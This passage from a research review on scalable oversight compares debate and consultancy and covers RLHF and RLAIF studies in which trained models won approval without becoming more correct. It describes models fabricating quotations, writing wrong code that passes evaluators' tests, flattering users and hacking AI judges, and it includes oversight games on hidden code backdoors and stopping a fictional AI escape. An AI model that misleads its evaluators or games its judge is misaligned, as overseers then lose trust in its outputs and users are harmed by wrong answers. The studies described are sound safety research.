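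Arnesen and colleagues' calibrated judge supports this objection, because the consultancy slope was flat with that judge instead of falling. But a slope can be flat even when the judge becomes easier to persuade. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68% while the consultant's win rate rose from 36% to 50%, the judge would have gone from accepting about 18% of wrong answers to about 32%, and would have accepted enough additional correct answers to offset those errors.

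The consultants' win rate also stopped at about 50%, where the ceiling on judge accuracy starts to fall. A larger model with more training might get well past that, even against a calibrated judge, and it is unclear from these results how that would affect accuracy.

Deference in AI judges can't explain the results from human judges. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and Michael and colleagues found the same difference with human debaters. The objection therefore weakens the evidence that consultancy gets steadily worse with optimisation more than it weakens the case that debate is better than consultancy.

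### Letting the model choose its answer

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) set out to remove another handicap of assigned consultancy. In his version, the model learns to argue as convincingly as possible for an answer it chooses, and after training the user adopts whatever answer it chooses. This can work even if the model optimizes only for approval, because it will choose the correct answer whenever its best case for that answer is more convincing to the judge than its best case for the wrong one.

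Roger argued that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose correct answers are slightly easier to defend, but the judge's reactions vary so much that the better case wins a debate only a little over half the time. A trained consultant can't predict those reactions, so its best strategy is to choose the answer that is easier to defend on average, which is always the correct one. Roger thought there was a 70% chance that open consultancy, with reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues ran open consultancies but did not train the models, so their experiments don't settle his prediction.

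In the comments, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments defended the even split between correct and wrong answers, because without it a judge can score well by accepting everything. The commenter added that a debater could also choose its answer, and such a debate would be the fair comparison. Roger agreed that debate could gain the same benefit, and accepted assigned consultancy as a baseline for researchers trying to make debate work.

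A second commenter disputed the assumption that *c*_correct is higher. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who sees only one may accept either. On questions where the wrong answer is more convincing, a scheming consultant that chooses its own side will argue for the wrong answer every time, while one assigned a side at random will argue for the right answer half the time. Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but thought that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

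Khan and colleagues' results give Roger some support, since consultants won more often with correct answers than with wrong ones, even after heavy selection. But open consultancy fails on each question where a consultant would win more often with the wrong answer, and these averages over many questions don't show how many such cases there are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* nevertheless calls open consultancy the cleaner baseline, because it doesn't force the model to defend a wrong answer.

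A model that chooses its own answer may choose the one the judge already favours. María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models which side of a moral or contentious question they wanted to defend, and described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when the judge was not described. If the judge's prejudice is wrong, open consultancy can reward the model for confirming it.

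### Whether models argue badly for what they reject

Khan and colleagues suspected that RLHF had inclined their debaters to be honest. Michael and colleagues likewise thought that honesty training might partly explain GPT-4's failure to deceive their judges. If so, a model trained to deceive might be no more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one.

Carro and colleagues measured what models believed before making them argue. They began with 300 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each model every question five times, then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its position. On the remaining 145, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings, and persuaded the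 judge more often in consultancy, when they defended what they believed.

The models won more often when they argued for the position they held, even though their arguments for the other side were no worse. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's position as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

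Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI. The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of the debaters. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, debaters would win when arguing for those beliefs, even with worse arguments. This effect should be much weaker in a debate about a story the judge has never read. Carro and colleagues' questions also have no correct answers, so their study cannot measure judge accuracy.

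Arnesen and colleagues have more direct evidence. They asked their debater, before DPO training, which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one on 66% of the questions. Judge accuracy in debate was 82.5% on those questions and 66% on the ones where the model chose the wrong answer. Accuracy on these latter questions was still clearly above chance, and it rose significantly as the debaters improved. The debater's choice is only a rough measure of what it believed, since the model had been trained to defend assigned answers, not to choose them. Even so, the result suggests that the story's evidence helps the correct answer whichever side the model prefers.

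The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study had no honesty training of this kind, and they fooled judges in 40% of dishonest consultancies. Judges still reached the most accurate verdicts when these people debated each other. Honesty training may well explain why GPT-4 was a harmless consultant, but it can't explain why debate helped judges when the debaters were human.

### Optimisation strength in image experiments

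None of these studies could vary optimisation smoothly from none to the maximum. Image experiments in 2026 did this in a much simpler setting, adapted from the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells. The judge, a small neural network, saw four of them and had to assign the image to one of ten classes. A consultant that saw the whole image named a class and chose the four cells that best supported it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells and tried to lower the judge's confidence in the named class.

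The players were search programs that found the best moves against this particular judge. To weaken a player, the experimenters made it choose at random from the top-ranked share of its options. With a share of 100%, the player chose cells at random, and with a share containing only the best option, it was fully optimised. The main measure was how often the player named the correct class, because in practice the class it named would be the system's answer.

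At zero strength, the cells are random, and the player names the class that the judge rates highest on average over every possible choice of four cells. This combines the weak judge's own verdicts into an ensemble. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the judge was right 61% of the time with one random choice of cells, and the ensemble was right 94% of the time. The experimenters also used images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), and made a "whitened" version of each set, which removes simple statistical differences between the classes.

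| Image set | Ensemble (zero strength) | Consultancy (full strength) | Debate (full strength, four turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The judge in these tests was trained on random cells and then frozen, so it did not adapt to players that chose cells to persuade it. Stronger optimisation made the consultant's answers worse on all six sets, by 3 to 23 percentage points, while debate stayed close to the ensemble. Even at the optimisation strength where it did best, debate beat the ensemble by less than one point on four of the six sets and by at most 2.9 points on the other two. The opponent mostly kept the first player away from rare combinations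 of cells that fool the judge, and did little to help the judge work out anything new. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar protective effect in language models, where the judge's reliability fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable with one.

On five of the six sets, judge accuracy, by contrast, first rose as the consultant became stronger, because the consultant was choosing more informative cells, and fell only near full strength. A study could therefore find that stronger consultants raise or lower judge accuracy, depending on the range of strengths it tested.

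The experimenters then trained the judge on the cells that the players chose, using the true class of each image. Debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. On MNIST, when the judge could see which class the player had named, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy reached 75.5% and debate 76.2%. The judge had learned to accept the named class most of the time, but it penalised false claims often enough that the player usually did best by naming the true class.

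The comparison with the frozen judge is inexact, because the players facing trained judges were weaker, having searched only a small sample of the possible moves. The training also required correct labels, which nobody has for the questions that scalable oversight is meant to address. An ensemble of verdicts on random excerpts would probably do much worse relative to debate on QuALITY than it did on images, because random lines from a story rarely answer a question about it, while random cells of an image usually contain some evidence about its class.

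## Training on human approval: how models came to defend wrong answers

In ordinary RLHF, no second model points out false quotations. When Wen and colleagues trained models this way, human approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, and people became worse at judging the answers.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. Measuring it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is the rating one person gives under ordinary conditions, with limited time and some shortcuts. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model.

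Training directly raises only the training reward. Suppose hurried raters notice whether an argument contains quotations but don't check whether they are genuine. A reward model fitted to their ratings will score quotations highly, real or invented, so training can teach the model being trained to invent them. This can happen without anyone intending it or the developer knowing about the raters' weakness. Other people with the same weakness will then approve of the invented quotations too, even though their judgments weren't used in training.

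Sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them, can arise in the same way. People tend to approve of flattering answers, so a reward model fitted to their ratings favours flattery. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But when Sharma's team tested whether the model could mislead people, they told it to deceive them. Other researchers had trained models on harmful examples or on rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people without such instructions or training, and they call this behaviour unintended sophistry. Their evaluators gave no opinions, so sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with users can't explain the results.

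### Two tasks and 45 evaluators

For the first task, the model answered two-option QuALITY questions. It chose an option and wrote one argument for it, a minimal form of open consultancy in which the judge can't ask questions. The researchers first fine-tuned the model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to imitate arguments from the study by Michael and colleagues. They then trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using two different rewards.

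The task-specific reward model learned to imitate verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people judging arguments about the stories. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.

In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder, also a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues first ran a pilot to see how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

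This rule was a crude stand-in for a human judge, but it predicted people's verdicts fairly well. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the QuALITY answers. They could see the story and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science and engineering students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 65 people and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model during a trial phase. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and never judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence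 that the output was correct on a five-step scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

### More approval, more mistakes

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
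| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

With the task-specific reward, people were wrong more than half the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance. Some of these errors may come from correct answers that people rated "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection.

The changes in approval and error rate together indicate whether the extra approval went to correct or wrong answers. Approving one more wrong answer raises both figures, while approving one more correct answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose much more than approval. If about half the answers were correct both before and after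 training, people must have become about 22 points more likely to accept a wrong answer and about 10 points less likely to accept a correct one. On the same assumption, the general reward raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 17 points and of correct ones by about 2.

The false positive rates in the table show similar rises. They come from a smaller sample of roughly 100 questions per set-up.

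The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both conditions. On programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators' error rates rose in every set-up, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programs, where only ten people took part and the increase across evaluators was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

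People also became more confident in their mistakes. On QuALITY, more of them rated wrong answers at 100%. On programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because programmers hesitate to say difficult code has no bugs.

### What the wrong answers looked like afterwards

The model invented evidence for its QuALITY answers even before training, but the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it was more convincing. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, and the model chose the same wrong answer before and after training, that publishers would gain funds. It first defended this with a general argument, but after training it added what looked like quotations, with figures for how much open access would contribute to the British, American and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed with the trained model's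 answer because of these figures.

Some arguments used real passages selectively. In one story, the Belphins are robots, but both the untrained and trained models claimed they were an alien race. The untrained model quoted an irrelevant line. The trained model combined details suggesting that the Belphins came from another solar system and differed physically from people, and the evaluator accepted these as the evidence needed. Training also removed obvious contradictions. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model defended the same wrong answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

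Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. Yet the evaluator caught the untrained model's mistake, because its code was divided into clear parts that made the fault easy to find. The trained model had written nested loops without any helper functions, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed.

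The trained model also avoided mistakes that programmers look for first. For a problem about giving change in a cinema queue, the untrained model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and an evaluator spotted this immediately. The trained model's program had no such line and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, although it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. Their detector did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, although a similar one had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs under certain conditions. This may be because a model trained to sabotage represents the difference between its good and bad code, which is not necessary for a model rewarded for passing two tests.

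### Stories cut short

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who originally wanted to build on the study, re-ran its QuALITY experiment with the general reward. As in the original, reward rose but correctness did not. However, the trained model gave the same option letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-RL model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

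Chandna and colleagues suspected that the cause was a length limit in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the limit left room for fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the originals and judged that 88.6% of those used for training no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. According to Chandna and colleagues, this meant that the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it.

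They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before naming its answer instead of afterwards. Together, these changes raised correctness from 49% to 72%. To separate the causes, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Correctness stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

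Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking had disappeared even in that last run, because correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. Their definition of reward hacking is narrower than that of Wen and colleagues, which requires only that approval grow faster than correctness. A model whose reward rises while its correctness stays at chance may still be learning to persuade, and only a test with people could show whether it is.

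In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues write that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may do the same. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source, as earlier debate studies had done. They also describe the flawed rewards as an intended part of a "model organism", a simplified system built to study a failure. A reader on LessWrong objected that the paper had presented the set-up as natural and that other researchers often cite it that way.

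These results are only partly comparable with those of earlier studies. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the scoring model and the judges also lacked the story, but the debaters had all of it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so an invented quotation could count against a debater. In the QuALITY runs of Wen and colleagues, the model and its reward model usually lacked the information to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and nothing penalised the model for making things up. The results show that a model trained under these conditions can learn to fool people who have the story but little time, but they are poor evidence for how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

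This criticism applies less to the programming result. The length limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions remained complete, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They did not re-run that experiment. Its main weakness is the reward, which depended only on two easy tests. A real rater might also read the code and mark down a program that is hard to follow.

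### Capability or the training target

The study compared each model before and after training, not larger models with smaller ones, so it doesn't test whether more capable models mislead people more. The models became stronger in the sense used in debate tournaments, because they won more approval, but they didn't get better at the tasks.

A control experiment suggests that the training target was the cause. Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness then improved on both tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, the trained model's arguments were often unconvincing because it was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and many evaluators chose "unsure". Evaluators of the programs became more confident and better calibrated.

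The approval formula from the beginning of the report helps to explain why the target matters. If correct answers become more common, approval rises only to the extent that judges accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is TPR − FPR. With half the answers correct,

TPR − FPR = 1 − 2 × error rate

Before training on the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate was 42.9%, which means they approved correct answers only about 14 points more often than wrong ones. Making ten more answers in every hundred correct would therefore have raised approval by only 1.4 points, while getting evaluators to approve wrong answers ten points more often would have raised it by 5. A reward model without access to the story offers even less incentive to be correct, since it can reward a correct answer only if that answer happens to sound better.

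This calculation changes if the judge can tell right from wrong or the model can work out the answer. Chandna and colleagues' repaired run improved both abilities at once. It shows that a general reward built from human preferences can make a model more accurate when both the model and the reward model have the evidence. Nobody measured people's false positive rate, so the run doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became easier to catch.

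Suppose the share of wrong answers that people accept had risen from 41% to 65%, as it did with the task-specific reward, while the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. Accepted wrong answers would then have fallen from about 21% of all answers to about 18%. Users would be slightly better off overall but much worse at noticing errors. Both effects could grow as models improve, and correctness figures alone would not show the second.

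The three-minute time limit also matters, because reading a whole 5,000-token story in that time would require about 1,200 words a minute. The evaluators could only search for passages. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' skill. With half an hour, people might have found that a quotation was not in the story. The extra time might have helped less with a program that fails only on unusual inputs, because the evaluator would still have to think of the right test.

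### Feedback after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, observes that chatbots usually receive feedback on the conversation itself, before users know how their decision turned out. To rate the advice, users must predict its consequences, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. Under the proposed method, an evaluator, either a person or another language model, sees a simulated outcome of the decision before giving a rating.

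With hindsight feedback, a tenant would rate legal advice after seeing a simulated dispute with her landlord, instead of when she can judge only how good the advice sounds. This removes the reward for false hope, provided that the simulation is accurate. If the simulator also wrongly treats the lease as entitling her to the deposit, it will show her winning, and she will approve of the wrong advice. On QuALITY, seeing the outcome would mean learning the correct answer, so training on hindsight ratings would be close to training on the true reward. Hindsight therefore helps most when a mistake has visible consequences and simulating them is easier than checking the answer.

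This remedy may matter more for feedback from users than for feedback from paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that optimising for user feedback has already created one in production systems. A user who asks about her own plans often has a view that a model can flatter, and often won't know for months whether her decision was right. A paid rater usually has less at stake and can be told to check the facts.

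Fixing one known weakness in the reward can also lead the model to exploit another. If a developer penalizes long answers, for example, the model might become more assertive instead. As with the false positive rate, the developer has to measure again after training, using fresh outputs and checking for several weaknesses at once.

### The two 2024 studies side by side

| | Khan and colleagues, debate | Wen and colleagues, QuALITY |
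|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Two, for opposite answers | One |
| Who picks the answer to defend | The experimenter | The model |
| What the judge sees | Both arguments with quotations checked, but not the story | One argument and the whole story |
| Time allowed | No limit, according to Wen and colleagues | Three minutes |
| What the advocate had to work from | The whole story | Usually only its opening, in training |
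| How outputs were optimised | Selection and revision at answer time | Reinforcement learning on a reward model |
| As approval rose, judge accuracy | Rose | Fell |

All of these conditions differ at once, and GPT-4-Turbo was also far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Comparing the two headline results therefore can't show which difference reversed the direction of the result.

Experiments within the debate literature separate some of these differences. Khan and colleagues' judges also became less accurate when a single consultant grew more persuasive, even though the experiment involved no training, time limit or shortened story. Arnesen and colleagues trained their models to win a judge's approval, and judges' accuracy rose in debate and stayed flat in consultancy. The best-supported difference is therefore the presence of an opponent, or at least of a case for each side.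 These results also show that training on approval does not always make judges less accurate.

The effects of checked quotations and of the time limit have not been separated. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and the model trained by Wen and colleagues did invent passages. Researchers could test both factors without training new models by showing new evaluators the same arguments with false quotations marked and giving some of them half an hour instead of three minutes.

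## Training against an AI judge, and whether the capability gap sets the damage

Wen and colleagues trained their models on stand-ins for human ratings. RLAIF uses an AI judge's verdicts instead. These are cheap enough that researchers can repeat the training with many combinations of model and judge to study what makes judge hacking worse.

One explanation for the damage is that it grows with the capability gap, meaning how far the trained model is ahead of its judge. If so, a judge that works today will fail once the model has improved enough. A competing explanation is that the damage depends on how readily the judge accepts wrong answers to begin with, in which case an accurate judge could remain useful for much longer.

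### How training finds the judge's errors

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each step, the model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight. The judge, which has no answer key, gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

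advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The judge stays frozen throughout.

If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*). This is 1.73 when the judge accepts two of eight answers and 0.58 when it accepts six. A mistaken acceptance therefore has the most influence on problems where the judge accepts few other answers.

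Suppose all eight of a model's answers to a hard problem are wrong. A perfect judge would reject them all, and the model would learn nothing from that problem. A judge with a false positive rate of 25% accepts about two, and the training update makes answers like those two more common. The judge then receives more of the wrong answers it tends to accept, so its false positive rate rises even though the judge itself has not changed.

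Correct answers earn rewards too, so accuracy can rise if the model can find them and the judge reliably prefers them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly.

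### Oversight as a contest of ratings

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a guard and a usually more capable model that tries to evade it. Every language model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena and, for each game, one rating as guard and another as evader. The guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between its game rating and the evader's, calculated with the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters.

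The researchers propose that a game rating *E* depends on the general rating *g* in three phases:

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is below *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is above *g*₂

A model whose general ability is below *g*₁ can't play the game at all. Above *g*₂, it already plays perfectly, so more ability doesn't help. Between the two, α measures how much general ability helps in this game. Models that wrote programs for a simple counting game showed all three phases.

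| Game | The guard's task | As evaders get stronger | As guards get stronger | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | They improve | They improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Little change | They improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault in a program | They improve a lot | They improve a little | 10.0% |
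| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Little change | They improve | 9.4% |

The success rates in the last column assume a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that made it most likely that every step would succeed. The 51.7% for debate is close to what guessing would achieve, since the judge picks one of two sides. In the other games, a guard that played at random would almost never win.

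These low rates seem to favour the gap account, but the fitted curves are less clear. Let *m*_guard and *m*_evader be the slopes of the straight part of each curve. The evader's lead in game rating is then

lead = constant + *m*_evader × (*g*_evader − *g*_guard) + (*m*_evader − *m*_guard) × *g*_guard

The gap in general ability determines the lead by itself only if the two slopes are equal. In debate and the wargame, *m*_evader is close to zero, so the lead depends almost entirely on the guard's ability, which fits the judge account. This is unsurprising for debate, because both debaters get stronger together.

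The backdoor code results come closest to supporting the gap account. Stronger evaders won much more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when it came from a stronger model.

Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive but didn't train them, so their curves don't show what happens when a model is optimised against a fixed judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did train models, and found that a weaker judge led to faster hacking. However, weakening a judge both widens the capability gap and makes the judge less accurate, so the faster hacking could be due to either.

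### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

Separating the accounts requires pairings with similar capability gaps but different judges. Wang (2026) set out to provide them in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (both tiny by current standards), on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one solved 61%.

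The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution and, without reasoning first, answered yes or no when asked if the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge leaned towards yes. Wang trained 12 pairings of model and judge, with two to four runs each.

Wang measured the quality of each judge before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The depth of hacking compares the judge's false positive rate late in training with its rate at the start, FPR₀:

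depth = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

A depth of 0 means that the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before, and a depth of 1 means that it accepts all of them. Six of the pairings show the range of results, with acceptance and accuracy measured at the start and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Trained model | AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
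| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points in any pairing, and it fell under the weaker judges. The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The 7B judge, for example, accepted a solution in which only the final addition was wrong.

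As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so rewarding the judge's approval explains why it had failed to improve. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved under any judge. But it ended the control at about 32%, whereas it fell to 2% or 9% under the weakest judges, so the training method can't explain that fall.

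Accuracy during training could have misled a developer into thinking that the larger model was learning mathematics. Models answer with some randomness while they train, and the accuracy of these random answers rose 23 points in 50 steps under the 3B judge. The model's most probable answers, which Wang used for the main evaluation, improved by only 3.5 points, again within the range of chance. Training had mostly made the random answers more like the ones the model already favoured.

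### Comparisons that contradict the gap account

Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the gap in this study is mostly the judge's lead over the model. If the gap sets the damage, a judge with a bigger lead should resist hacking for longer. Wang measured the lead as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the model's accuracy, and specified two comparisons before running the last experiments needed for them.

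| Comparison | Pairing | Judge's lead | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B model, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B model, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B model, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B model, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger capability lead began to fail sooner and eventually accepted more wrong answers. It was also the less accurate judge, as the judge account would predict.

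Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between the judge's AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), meaning that models fooled the better judges less deeply. The correlation between the judge's lead and depth was −0.30, and its interval included zero. But 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. The two measures also overlap heavily, because there were only two trained models and Wang's measure of the lead is the judge's AUC, in log-odds, minus a fixed number for each model. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of hacking was distinguishable from zero.

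Keeping the judge fixed and changing only the model is a more direct test, and it showed no consistent advantage for the more capable model. Under the 7B judge, the larger model reached a depth of 0.5 in about half as many steps as the smaller one, but the two took about equally long to reach 0.3. Under the 3B judge, the larger model was slower to reach 0.3. However, a threefold difference in size is small compared with the differences that worry people who work on scalable oversight.

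A judge's size was a poor guide to its quality across model families, although within each family the larger judge did better. With the same 0.5B model, depth reached 0.37 under the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 under an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 under a 7B OLMo-2 judge.

The study barely tests the most important case, a judge weaker than the model it judges. Only one judge was smaller than the model, and it solved the problems almost as well (58.5% against 61%). The model misled this judge about as much as it misled a larger judge with similar accuracy. But both judges came to accept nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller one could hardly have done worse. Wang's results are evidence against the claim that the capability gap alone determines the damage, but they don't establish that a good judge would keep rejecting wrong answers from a much stronger model.

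### When a model judges itself

A model can hack a judge that is no weaker than itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models judge their own answers to GSM8K problems, then trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance did not inflate. The extra approval went to wrong answers, as it did when people judged the output of Wen and colleagues' models.

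Accuracy was so low because Zhou had deliberately stopped the models from reasoning at length before they answered. This left many wrong answers to exploit. How many there are limits the possible damage, as the approval formula shows. If *p* is the share of correct answers, then

approval − *p* = (1 − *p*) × FPR − *p* × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − *p*

The inequality holds because the false positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the last term can only reduce the total. With 20% of answers correct, approval can overstate accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and in Zhou's experiment the overstatement was 74 points. When the model could reason at length, it started with 84% of its answers correct, so the limit was 16 points. The overstatement after training was 9 points.

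A more capable model can do less damage on a given task because it makes fewer mistakes. This protects users only partly, since the judge accepted 54% of the model's remaining wrong answers after training, even when the model could reason at length. Developers also tend to give stronger models harder tasks, where the share of wrong answers rises again.

Adding other judges helped only a little. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not used in training accepted 57% of the 4B model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if three judges from different families all approved it. In the best of three runs, the share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 44% to 55%. Using the three judges together as the training reward gave worse results, because the model learned to satisfy all of them.

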